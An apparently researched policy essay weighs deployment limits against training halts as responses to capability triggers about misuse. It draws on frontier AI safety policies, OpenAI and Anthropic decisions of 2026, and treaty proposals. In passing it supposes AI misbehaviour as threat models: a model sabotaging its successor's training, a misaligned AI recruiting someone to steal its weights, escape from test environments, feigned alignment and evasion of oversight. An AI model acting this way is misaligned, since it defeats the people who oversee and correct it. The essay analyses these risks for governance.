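# Why misuse-based capability triggers may call for deployment limits rather than training halts

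## Capability triggers, training halts and deployment limits

In AI governance, a capability trigger is a specified ability that sets off a pre-agreed response once a model is found to have it. A standard example is the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The response can be a deployment limit, which restricts who may use a trained model, for what, and with which protections, or withholds the model altogether. It can also be a training halt, which stops one developer, one country or all parties to an agreement from training new or stronger models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of those policies contained capability triggers, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Some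 treaty proposals also rely on such triggers.

The most common triggers concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Training halts and deployment limits act at different points in a model's life, so we can compare them by following one model from beginning to end and asking who could use it to do harm at each point.

### The life of a model

Development starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks. Pretraining produces the model weights, the numbers that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can use to run the model. At this point the model has no customers and normally no tools, so harm would mostly have to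 come through someone stealing the weights.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks and rewards good results, and some of those tasks involve running code or using other software. The model therefore acts on computers before it has any customers, and it can do damage there even though nobody wants it to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to that danger by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

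The company then uses the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of this stage, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking abilities. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. The paper identifies two sources of harm during this stage, the model's own behaviour and employees or contractors who abuse their access. Staff may also work with versions that lack the usual refusal training, which makes misuse easier.

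Limited access lets people outside the developer use a model for the first time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, because it believed the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. The people who could misuse the model now include the partners' staff and, presumably, anybody who gets hold of their accounts.

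General release opens the model to the public, usually through an app or a programming interface. Many more people could then misuse it, but the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer can therefore still withdraw the model or apply safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring, to stop users from getting dangerous help. Gradual, gated and hosted releases are intermediate options, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may call for different forms of release.

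The last stage, which many models never reach, is publishing the weights. Anyone can then download the model, and its developer can no longer restrict its use. As Delaney and colleagues observe of stolen weights, a person who holds a copy can retrain it until the safety measures are gone.

The model's own behavior could cause harm as soon as it starts to act, which happens during reinforcement learning. Outsiders with bad intentions, however, would have to steal the model to misuse it until the developer gives some of them access.

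### Whether the harm needs a person who wants it

Misuse and loss of control differ in whether the harm requires a person who wants it. A misuse trigger is a capability trigger that concerns harm people could do with the model, such as a hacker using it to break into the control systems of a power grid. A loss-of-control trigger concerns harm from the model's own behaviour, or from AI improving AI without adequate human oversight. For example, a company might set a model to work on its successor, and the model might quietly sabotage the training though nobody asked it to.

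Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same line, for a practical reason, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They group dangers by whether a human or the AI has the bad intent, because the two call for very different measures. Against misuse, they would secure the weights, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor use and restrict access to vetted groups. Against misalignment (their term for an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent), they would try to train the model to have the right goals, and then treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training failed.

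The two sets of measures can even work against each other. A model that reliably does what its user wants is safer in one respect, but it is also more useful to a user who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

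Some cases are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a person who deliberately designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. That person intends the harm at first, but once the system is outside human control, the harm no longer depends on whether they still want it. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights, and they would combine the measures against misuse and misalignment in such mixed cases. Hacking ability is also hard to classify because the same skill is useful to a criminal and to a model trying to escape its test environment.

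### The "if" and the "then"

A capability trigger pairs a condition with a remedy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, stated its usual form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays deployment, development or both until they are. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

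Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can interactively advise a malicious actor, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, and Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. The scheme therefore includes a pause from the start, but as a fallback for a developer whose other protections are not ready.

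*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three measures on which a trigger could be based. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but a very poor guide to danger. The likelihood and severity of harm are what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate them reliably for AI. Capabilities fall between the two, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that they have become the most common choice.

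A capability test measures what a model could help someone do, but not how many people would try, how competent they are, or whether they can get access to the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer who ignores such factors may set the threshold too strictly, because harm may never materialise if malicious actors lack access. Meeting a capability trigger therefore does not by itself determine whether the developer should halt training or limit deployment.

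The condition does not always need a clear positive result, either. Karnofsky would leave a buffer, so that the remedy applies when tests show a model getting close to the capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### What the proposed conditions are about

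*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six conditions, called tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making and releasing one, and helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern cyber operations: raising a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the top intelligence services, and dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws. The fifth is making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and the sixth is automating AI research and development or dramatically accelerating it.

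Five of the six describe uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of doing something harmful compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Only the automation of AI research concerns the course of AI development itself, and even there Karnofsky worries about a country or company using its lead as well as about AI with dangerous goals. General abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight, which bear most directly on loss of control, appear only in a closing list of further possibilities.

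The five-to-one count reflects which triggers were proposed and is only weak evidence of where the danger lies. Karnofsky called his list a sketch. He chose abilities that might emerge soon and could guide the design of tests, and he left out some for which another tripwire could serve as an early warning. Evasion of oversight is hard to turn into a test of that sort.

His remedies mostly follow the same division. For both weapons tripwires, he asks that users be reliably unable to get dangerous help from the model and that the weights be secure, with stronger protection where states are the likely attackers. For AI research, he adds international coordination and a plan for detecting and avoiding AI that seeks power for itself. For the cyber tripwires, however, he suggests weighing a model's value to attackers and defenders before deploying it widely "or developing more powerful versions",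 so the remedy for a misuse trigger also covers further training.

### From safeguards to a training halt

The available remedies, from mildest to strongest, each leave something in place.

| Remedy | What the developer does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Offers the model to the public with refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring | Public access, and any dangerous help that users can still extract |
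| Vetted access | Admits only approved users, for approved purposes | Misuse by those users; all internal use |
| No release | Keeps the model inside the company | Misuse by staff; the model's own behaviour on company systems |
| No internal use | Stops running the finished model for its own work | The stored weights, which a thief could copy; the training of successors |
| No further training | Stops training new or stronger models | Every existing model, its weights, and whatever access people already have |

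The first four remedies are deployment limits and the fifth is a training halt. "Strongest" here refers to how much the developer gives up, because a training halt does not include the other four remedies. A company that only stops training leaves its released models as available to a would-be poisoner as before, and its competitors keep training. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later remedy can get them back.

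In their policies, companies treat withholding a model and halting its development as separate decisions. In December 2025, METR counted conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither. Anthropic has since issued a new version of its policy, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its own.

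METR also gives different reasons for halting deployment and halting development. Halting deployment makes sense when broad access would allow catastrophic misuse because safeguards are too weak or missing. Halting development makes sense when a model is gaining dangerous abilities and the developer cannot protect its weights from theft. It also makes sense for faults that developers can detect and address only during training, such as a model's feigned agreement with their aims.

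G42's policy separates deployment limits from development halts most clearly. If the company cannot protect the model well enough against misuse by users, it must restrict deployment; if it cannot secure the model well enough, it must pause further development. Meta will not release a model that gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, and it will stop development if the model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. According to METR, both policies cover only cyber dangers and biological or chemical ones, so both companies have already attached development halts to misuse triggers.

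According to the mismatch claim, a misuse trigger shows what people could do with a model if they had access to it, so the fitting response is to limit who can use it and how. On this view, a training halt mainly addresses dangers that arise within the model or from AI improving AI, so it belongs with loss-of-control triggers.

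## The case for answering misuse triggers with deployment limits

The argument behind the mismatch claim applies when tests show that a model could help people build weapons or attack computer systems. It has five steps:

1. People can do harm with the model only if they can use it.
2. Restricting who can use it, or adding safeguards, therefore reduces the harm.
3. The model already exists when the tests reveal the ability, so stopping later training does not remove the danger.
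4. A training halt also stops beneficial and defensive work.
5. A developer can limit a release quickly and lift the limit later.

Steps 1 and 3 hold almost by definition. Step 2 is right that restrictions reduce harm, but the size of the reduction depends on how well they work. Steps 4 and 5, which compare the downsides of the two remedies, are the weakest, because withholding a model also delays useful work, and a developer can lift a training halt as well as a deployment limit.

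### Access as the route to harm

Shah and colleagues start from step 1 in their account of Google DeepMind's approach. They define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Such harm requires a user, so they aim to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities.

This works only if "access" covers every way of reaching the model. A thief with a copy of the weights has access, and so does an employee. Shah and colleagues therefore want to limit how many people can access the weights on their own authority. Researchers would do their normal work through software interfaces, which the company would harden against attack.

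Their definition requires misuse to go against the developer's intent, so it excludes company leaders who use their own model to seize power. Keeping the model inside the company does nothing about that danger and may make it worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release is probably bad for anyone who counts extreme concentration of power as a misuse risk. The essay's guess is that public release looks good on most people's values, unless they focus narrowly on human misuse over the next weeks or months. Weapons and hacking by outsiders fall within that narrow focus, so the objection doesn't undermine step 1 for them. It does mean that a deployment limit can reduce one kind of misuse while increasing another.

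To act on step 2, a developer has to find out what the model can do, add protections and test whether they hold. Shah and colleagues would first identify plausible ways for attackers to cause severe harm, then build a set of tasks that stand in for the abilities an attacker would need and set a score above which misuse becomes possible. Only a model that scores above this threshold needs special protections, such as monitoring with classifiers that estimate how likely an exchange is to be harmful. Removing the dangerous ability from the model would be ideal, but developers have no reliable way to do it, and it might ruin legitimate uses.

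The company's own testers then try to misuse the protected model. Their failure suggests that outsiders would fail too, but Shah and colleagues call this inference naive on its own because a real attacker may put in far more effort. To compensate, they would give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections or a weakened version of them. They would also separate the testers from the people who built the protections, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. Even then, the tests measure how hard the dangerous ability is to reach, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to the overall risk will take more research.

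Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", yet he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He gives no measurements to support this judgement and does not extend it to future systems.

### What a training halt leaves in place

Suppose a company tests a finished model and finds that it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Stopping all training would not make that model any less dangerous, so someone would still have to restrict it, whatever happens to the next one. Step 3 is therefore hard to dispute for a finished model.

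The case for deployment limits is weaker when the tests take place during training. A developer who tests a half-trained model, or who leaves the buffer that Karnofsky recommends, can stop before the more dangerous version exists. Shah and colleagues expect developers to forecast when a model will reach a threshold and to prepare protections in time, because they assume that AI progress is continuous enough to allow it. A developer could also use a good forecast to postpone the training run.

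Step 3 therefore shows that a training halt is not enough by itself. A halt could still be useful, because the next model may give attackers much more help than the current one. Whether that matters depends on how well the developer could restrict the next model, as a small calculation shows.

### A simple model of the two remedies

Three factors determine how many additional attacks to expect from a model:

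expected extra attacks = people with access who would try × share who get past the safeguards × added chance of success

The last factor is uplift, the number of percentage points the model adds to a person's chance of success. If a person would succeed 2% of the time with other tools and 3% of the time with the model, the uplift is one percentage point.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people with access to a model would try to use it for an attack, 10% of them would get past the safeguards, and the model would raise their chance of success by one percentage point. We would then expect 1,000 × 10% × 1% = 1 extra successful attack.

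Deployment limits reduce the first two factors. If the developer admits only vetted users, and 50 of the people who would try still get in, the result falls to 50 × 10% × 1% = 0.05. If the model stays public but better safeguards fail only 2% of the time, the result is 1,000 × 2% × 1% = 0.2.

A training halt prevents a successor but changes none of the three factors for the existing model, so it leaves the expected number at 1. If the successor would add three percentage points, and the developer released it with the same weak safeguards, the expected number would rise to 1,000 × 10% × 3% = 3. The halt therefore avoids two further attacks, assuming that attackers would switch to the better model.

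A developer can also combine the remedies. The table gives the expected extra attacks under each deployment policy, with and without a halt, assuming each policy works equally well on both models.

| Deployment policy | With a halt (existing model only) | Without a halt (successor released too) | Attacks the halt prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access, 10% get past safeguards | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Public access, 2% get past safeguards | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
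| Vetted access, 50 people who would try | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On these figures, either deployment limit alone leaves fewer attacks (0.6 or 0.15) than a training halt alone (1), even though training continues. A halt also prevents fewer attacks when the deployment limits work better. It prevents two with weak safeguards and a tenth of one with vetted access.

That conclusion depends heavily on the limits working as well on the successor. If more than about 3.3% of would-be attackers got past the safeguards on the stronger model, a company that relied on those safeguards and kept training would expect more than one attack. It would have done better to halt training and leave the old model as it was. A more capable model might be harder to protect, or it might supply better monitoring, and the formula can't be used to predict which.

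The multiplication also doesn't show whether safeguards would fail for a few people or for everyone at once. People share ways around safeguards, so if one person finds a way, everyone may be able to use it. A 2% failure rate could mean that 20 of the 1,000 people get through. It could also mean a 2% chance that someone publishes a method that lets all 1,000 through. We would then expect ten attacks if the method were published and none otherwise. The average is 0.2 attacks either way, but the second case is much more alarming if each attack could start an epidemic. The formula also leaves out how many people each attack harms. It covers only people who use the model through its developer, so stolen copies and rival developers' models would need separate terms.

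### Evidence on the added chance of success

Nobody knows the real values of these factors, but researchers have tried to measure the last one for biology. The usual evidence is benchmarks, on which leading models outperform experts at answering questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Benchmarks do not test whether a person can physically carry out a protocol, or whether a novice can get expert-level help from a model and use it over a long task.

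Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in the largest public randomised trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic material. One group could use large language models, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which group was which, and independent judges assessed the results.

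The models did not help novices finish the whole sequence. About 5.2% of the group with models completed it, against 6.6% of the internet group (roughly four people against five). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit.

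In the formula's terms, the trial measured an added chance of minus 1.4 percentage points for the full sequence. Because so few people succeeded, a standard calculation gives a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points either way. The result is therefore compatible with no uplift, with the one point in the example above, and with the three points for the imagined successor. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take about a thousand people in each group.

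The result is evidence against the strongest fears about mid-2025 models, because the trial would have shown it if those models had turned most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about current models, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview and its successors came later and people have had more time to learn to work with such systems. The participants were beginners, so the trial does not measure what a model adds for a trained biologist or a state laboratory. Completing these tasks is also only part of making and releasing a weapon.

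The trial is almost no guide to cyberattacks. A novice in a laboratory has to pipette accurately no matter what the model advises, whereas a hacker can let the model write and run the code. The last factor could therefore be close to zero for amateur biology and large for hacking, so the same model could need strict limits for hacking and hardly any for amateur biology.

### What each remedy costs

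The fourth step is about the good that a model could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Shah and colleagues similarly hope to use AI to patch vulnerable infrastructure quickly, so that even an attacker with a capable model could not do severe harm.

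Some of this defensive work is already happening. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei called the number representative of what AI-driven searches were uncovering across the industry. But existing models did that work. A training halt would leave them running, and defenders would lose only the extra help that better models might have given.

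Withholding a model denies defenders a tool that already exists. A company that keeps a strong bug-finding model to itself does more for security in the short run than one that never trains it, but only if it uses the model to fix other people's software as well as its own. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Step 4 therefore supports deployment limits that give defenders access first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners. It gives little support to withholding a model from everyone.

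Mythos is again the best example for the fifth step. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from Amodei's defence of the company's record, that Anthropic held the model back for four months and then lifted the limit. It could do this without asking any other company or government. A developer can also withdraw a model after release if it runs on the developer's own servers, but users keep what they have already learned, such as a working protocol they copied out. The claim that limits are quick therefore applies best before anyone outside the company has used the model.

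Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. A developer can also reverse its own training delay by starting the run later, though it loses time and money in the meantime. A single company can therefore reverse either a deployment limit or a training delay, but it loses ground with both. Step 5 is more persuasive against an international halt, which many governments would have to agree to start and might find hard to end on good terms.

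Developers also make decisions about deployment and training separately in practice. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan in August 2026 to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. Withholding the model kept it from outside attackers but did not address the other concerns in the same risk report, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and described signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

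### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI accepts the case for deployment limits up to a certain level of danger. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

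A group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In May 2026, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach. OpenAI announced a revision in August.

The High level matches the five-step argument closely. OpenAI withholds a model that could help people do harm until the protections are good enough, and it may continue training in the meantime. At the Critical level, OpenAI treats the danger as starting before release, even though the trigger is still misuse rather than loss of control. Astra, which led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards across all stages of training in August 2026, showed preliminary signs of crossing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity,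 the same field in which a High model needs protection only before deployment.

Requiring safeguards during development is still milder than requiring a halt. OpenAI may keep training a Critical model if it can contain and monitor the model well enough. If it can't, the requirement amounts to a halt, which is also Karnofsky's fallback.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 comes close to matching each danger to its own remedy. He writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He ties the risk of losing control of a model to how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

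Anthropic took separate steps on deployment and training that partly follow this division. It delayed the general release of some of its most advanced models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports the hold on releases. Amodei confirmed in a social media post, which Common Dreams reproduces, that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's "security and alignment".

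Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January 2027 but continued smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model weights and improve the alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than a hundred others. It set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and revised its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks.

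Doing this work before pretraining makes sense because better data cannot shape what a model has already learned from the old data, and the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist. A hold on release would have come too late for either purpose.

Under a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The company may use the model for safety and security work once it has approved it for internal use. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

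| Measure | Stated purpose | Danger it addresses | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on some general releases | Better detection and prevention of misuse | Misuse | Deployment limit |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Securing the weights; better alignment | Misuse after theft; loss of control | Short, partial training halt |
| 14-day wait before use in capability research | A brake on AI improving AI | Loss of control | Deployment limit on internal use |

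Only the hold on releases fits the mismatch claim neatly. The pretraining delay addresses misuse as well as loss of control, because Anthropic worries about who might steal the weights. The 14-day wait restricts how people use a finished model, yet it addresses AI improving AI, the standard example of a danger that supposedly calls for a training halt. Anthropic chose each remedy based partly on whether the danger came from people or from the model, but also on when the danger could arise and what work had to come first.

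Amodei also rejects a general pause, but not because of the mismatch between misuse triggers and training halts. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that AI could be built safely.

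### Powers to block training as well as release

Amodei wants legislation under which government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its general release and also its training or use inside the company, according to both Mathur and Mynavi News. UA.News (2026) reports in Chinese, in *OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing AI development*, that the tests would cover biology and cybersecurity as well as loss of control and national security. A misuse danger could therefore lead to an order to stop training.

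Another of his principles ties this power directly to capability thresholds. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. According to UA.News, he also considered capping the computing power companies may use to make AI more capable, but preferred thresholds set by a government agency.

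The condition about corresponding improvements keeps this proposal close to the case for deployment limits. A dangerous ability would not automatically stop training. If the developer's protection had not kept up with the ability, the authorities could block either deployment or training. How often they would block training depends on details that Amodei leaves to the agency, above all where the thresholds lie and how much protection is enough.

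The proposal goes further than Anthropic's earlier positions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, asked that governments be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A draft bill that Anthropic promoted to Congress in October was narrower. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model under the bill, and only if the model posed an imminent threat of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but points out that this draft is the only federal bill the company has supported. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, Common Dreams reports.

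Two other critics, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval could give companies official permission to continue dangerously. Their objection applies to deployment limits at least as much as to training halts. A developer who underestimates a model's danger will release it with too few safeguards, and a regulator who relies on the same tests will approve it.

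Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company has done. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when the run begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are ready. The blog accepts that the company probably did move something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A hold on release is partly easier to check, since customers can see which models they can use. They could see, for instance, that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But they cannot see which stronger models the company is holding back, or how its staff are using them.

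## The case for halting training on misuse triggers

Several published texts call for halting the development of AI models, as well as their release, in response to dangers that include misuse. They differ in what triggers the halt and how much has to stop.

### Texts that tie a stop in development to misuse

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its protections could not keep the risk below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it decides whether help with weapons or cyberattacks counts. The promise covers only the company's own models. METR names IBM and Samsung among the companies that published safety policies in response.

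Meta's original policy, which required a stop only for cyber and weapons dangers, was more explicit. In version 1.1, Meta wrote "we will stop development" for a model at the highest risk level, called critical, if it could not mitigate the risk. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the bar for the cyber outcomes very high. If so, Meta would rarely have had to stop.

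Meta has since replaced that policy. In the second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the measure for a critical model is headed "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta will continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". Meta may still have to stop, but the new wording gives it more room to continue. METR observed in 2025 that there was no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable. Companies also use different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), some measure risk against a fixed point in the past, and others count only what their model adds to existing dangers.

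The new version also gives a reason for stopping that the other texts lack. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't make its release safe, the company would have to tightly restrict access to the weights. Meta considers such restrictions "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a broad team has to work with the model. Protecting the model against misuse would therefore stop work on it anyway. This is a good reason to stop developing that model, but not other models that the company could still work on safely.

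Meta's risk analysis otherwise supports the mismatch claim. The company expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come mostly from hostile use of models it has deployed, but it thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal use.

A stop at one company does little if its competitors continue. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have them stop together. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses "certain research and development activities" and the other developers are told. They pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after analysing the capability and adopting precautions. One company's failed bioweapons test could therefore halt work at all of them, though how much depends on what counts as related.

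Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. Under two of them, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. A developer could cross the cyberattack line just by training a system with that ability. A model that nobody can access arguably doesn't cross the weapons line, because it doesn't make anyone more able to design weapons. For dangerous models that already exist, the scientists wanted governments to be able to limit deployment by curbing distribution and operation.

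Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. The treaty would require developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would have "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". These risks include both malicious use and malfunction, so a misuse finding could lead to a pause.

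The most detailed clause is in Article IV of the draft treaty on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Runs below 10²² operations need no approval, but developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to an international agency in advance, and the agency may monitor them. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it may pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers them safe.

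The phrase "worrisome capabilities" is broad enough to include skill with pathogens. But the clause only affects training runs small enough to be legal, because the ban already covers all larger runs, regardless of what the model can do.

| Text | What sets off the stop | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Risk above the company's own threshold despite mitigation | Development and deployment of that model |
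| Meta, second version | A critical model whose risk Meta cannot bring down | Development and deployment of that model |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Certain research and development at every participating company |
| Beijing red lines | Crossing a line on weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement, power-seeking or deception | Distribution and operation of the model |
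| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unacceptable risk found in audits | Development above a computing threshold |
| Article IV | Worrisome capabilities or behaviour during a monitored run | That run, or a whole class of runs |

The companies' promises would each stop work on one model. Only *Coordinated Pausing* and the two treaties could stop other developers as well, and all three are meant to address more than misuse. Amodei's proposed federal legislation would likewise let the authorities block training over several kinds of danger.

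### Dangerous skills as an alarm

To find and exploit an unknown flaw in an operating system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, test ideas and recover from mistakes over a long task. AI research and escaping from a test environment require much the same skills. A misuse trigger may therefore mean that the developer is close to building a system that is dangerous in itself, which would be a reason to act even if no criminal ever gets to use the model.

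Some evidence suggests that these skills rise together. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe current AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. By their figures, capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Biology offers weaker evidence, because a model can know a lot about pathogens without being good at long, independent work.

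An early alarm would be valuable because progress may speed up as models approach dangerous capabilities. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that existing models already help researchers build their successors, and argues that going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. The later a pause begins, the less time a cheater would need to reach those capabilities. Because evasion of oversight is so hard to test for, a misuse trigger might be the best early warning available.

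An alarm's usefulness depends on how often it goes off falsely. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models would have successors nobody could control, and that the misuse trigger goes off for 18 of those 20 and for 24 of the other 80. Then 18 of the 42 alarms, or 43%, are correct, and only 2 of the 58 models without an alarm would have such successors.

Halting after every alarm means 18 timely halts and 24 needless ones. That is worthwhile if the loss from a needless halt is less than 75% of the loss a timely halt prevents. Halting the other 58 models as well would add 2 timely halts and 56 needless ones, which is worthwhile only if that percentage is below about 4%. The alarm therefore changes the decision only for people who put the percentage between about 4% and 75%. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake would probably put it below 4% and want to halt without waiting for an alarm.

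These figures are invented, and real ones could be much worse. If models improve until every new one meets the trigger, it no longer distinguishes the dangerous models from the rest.

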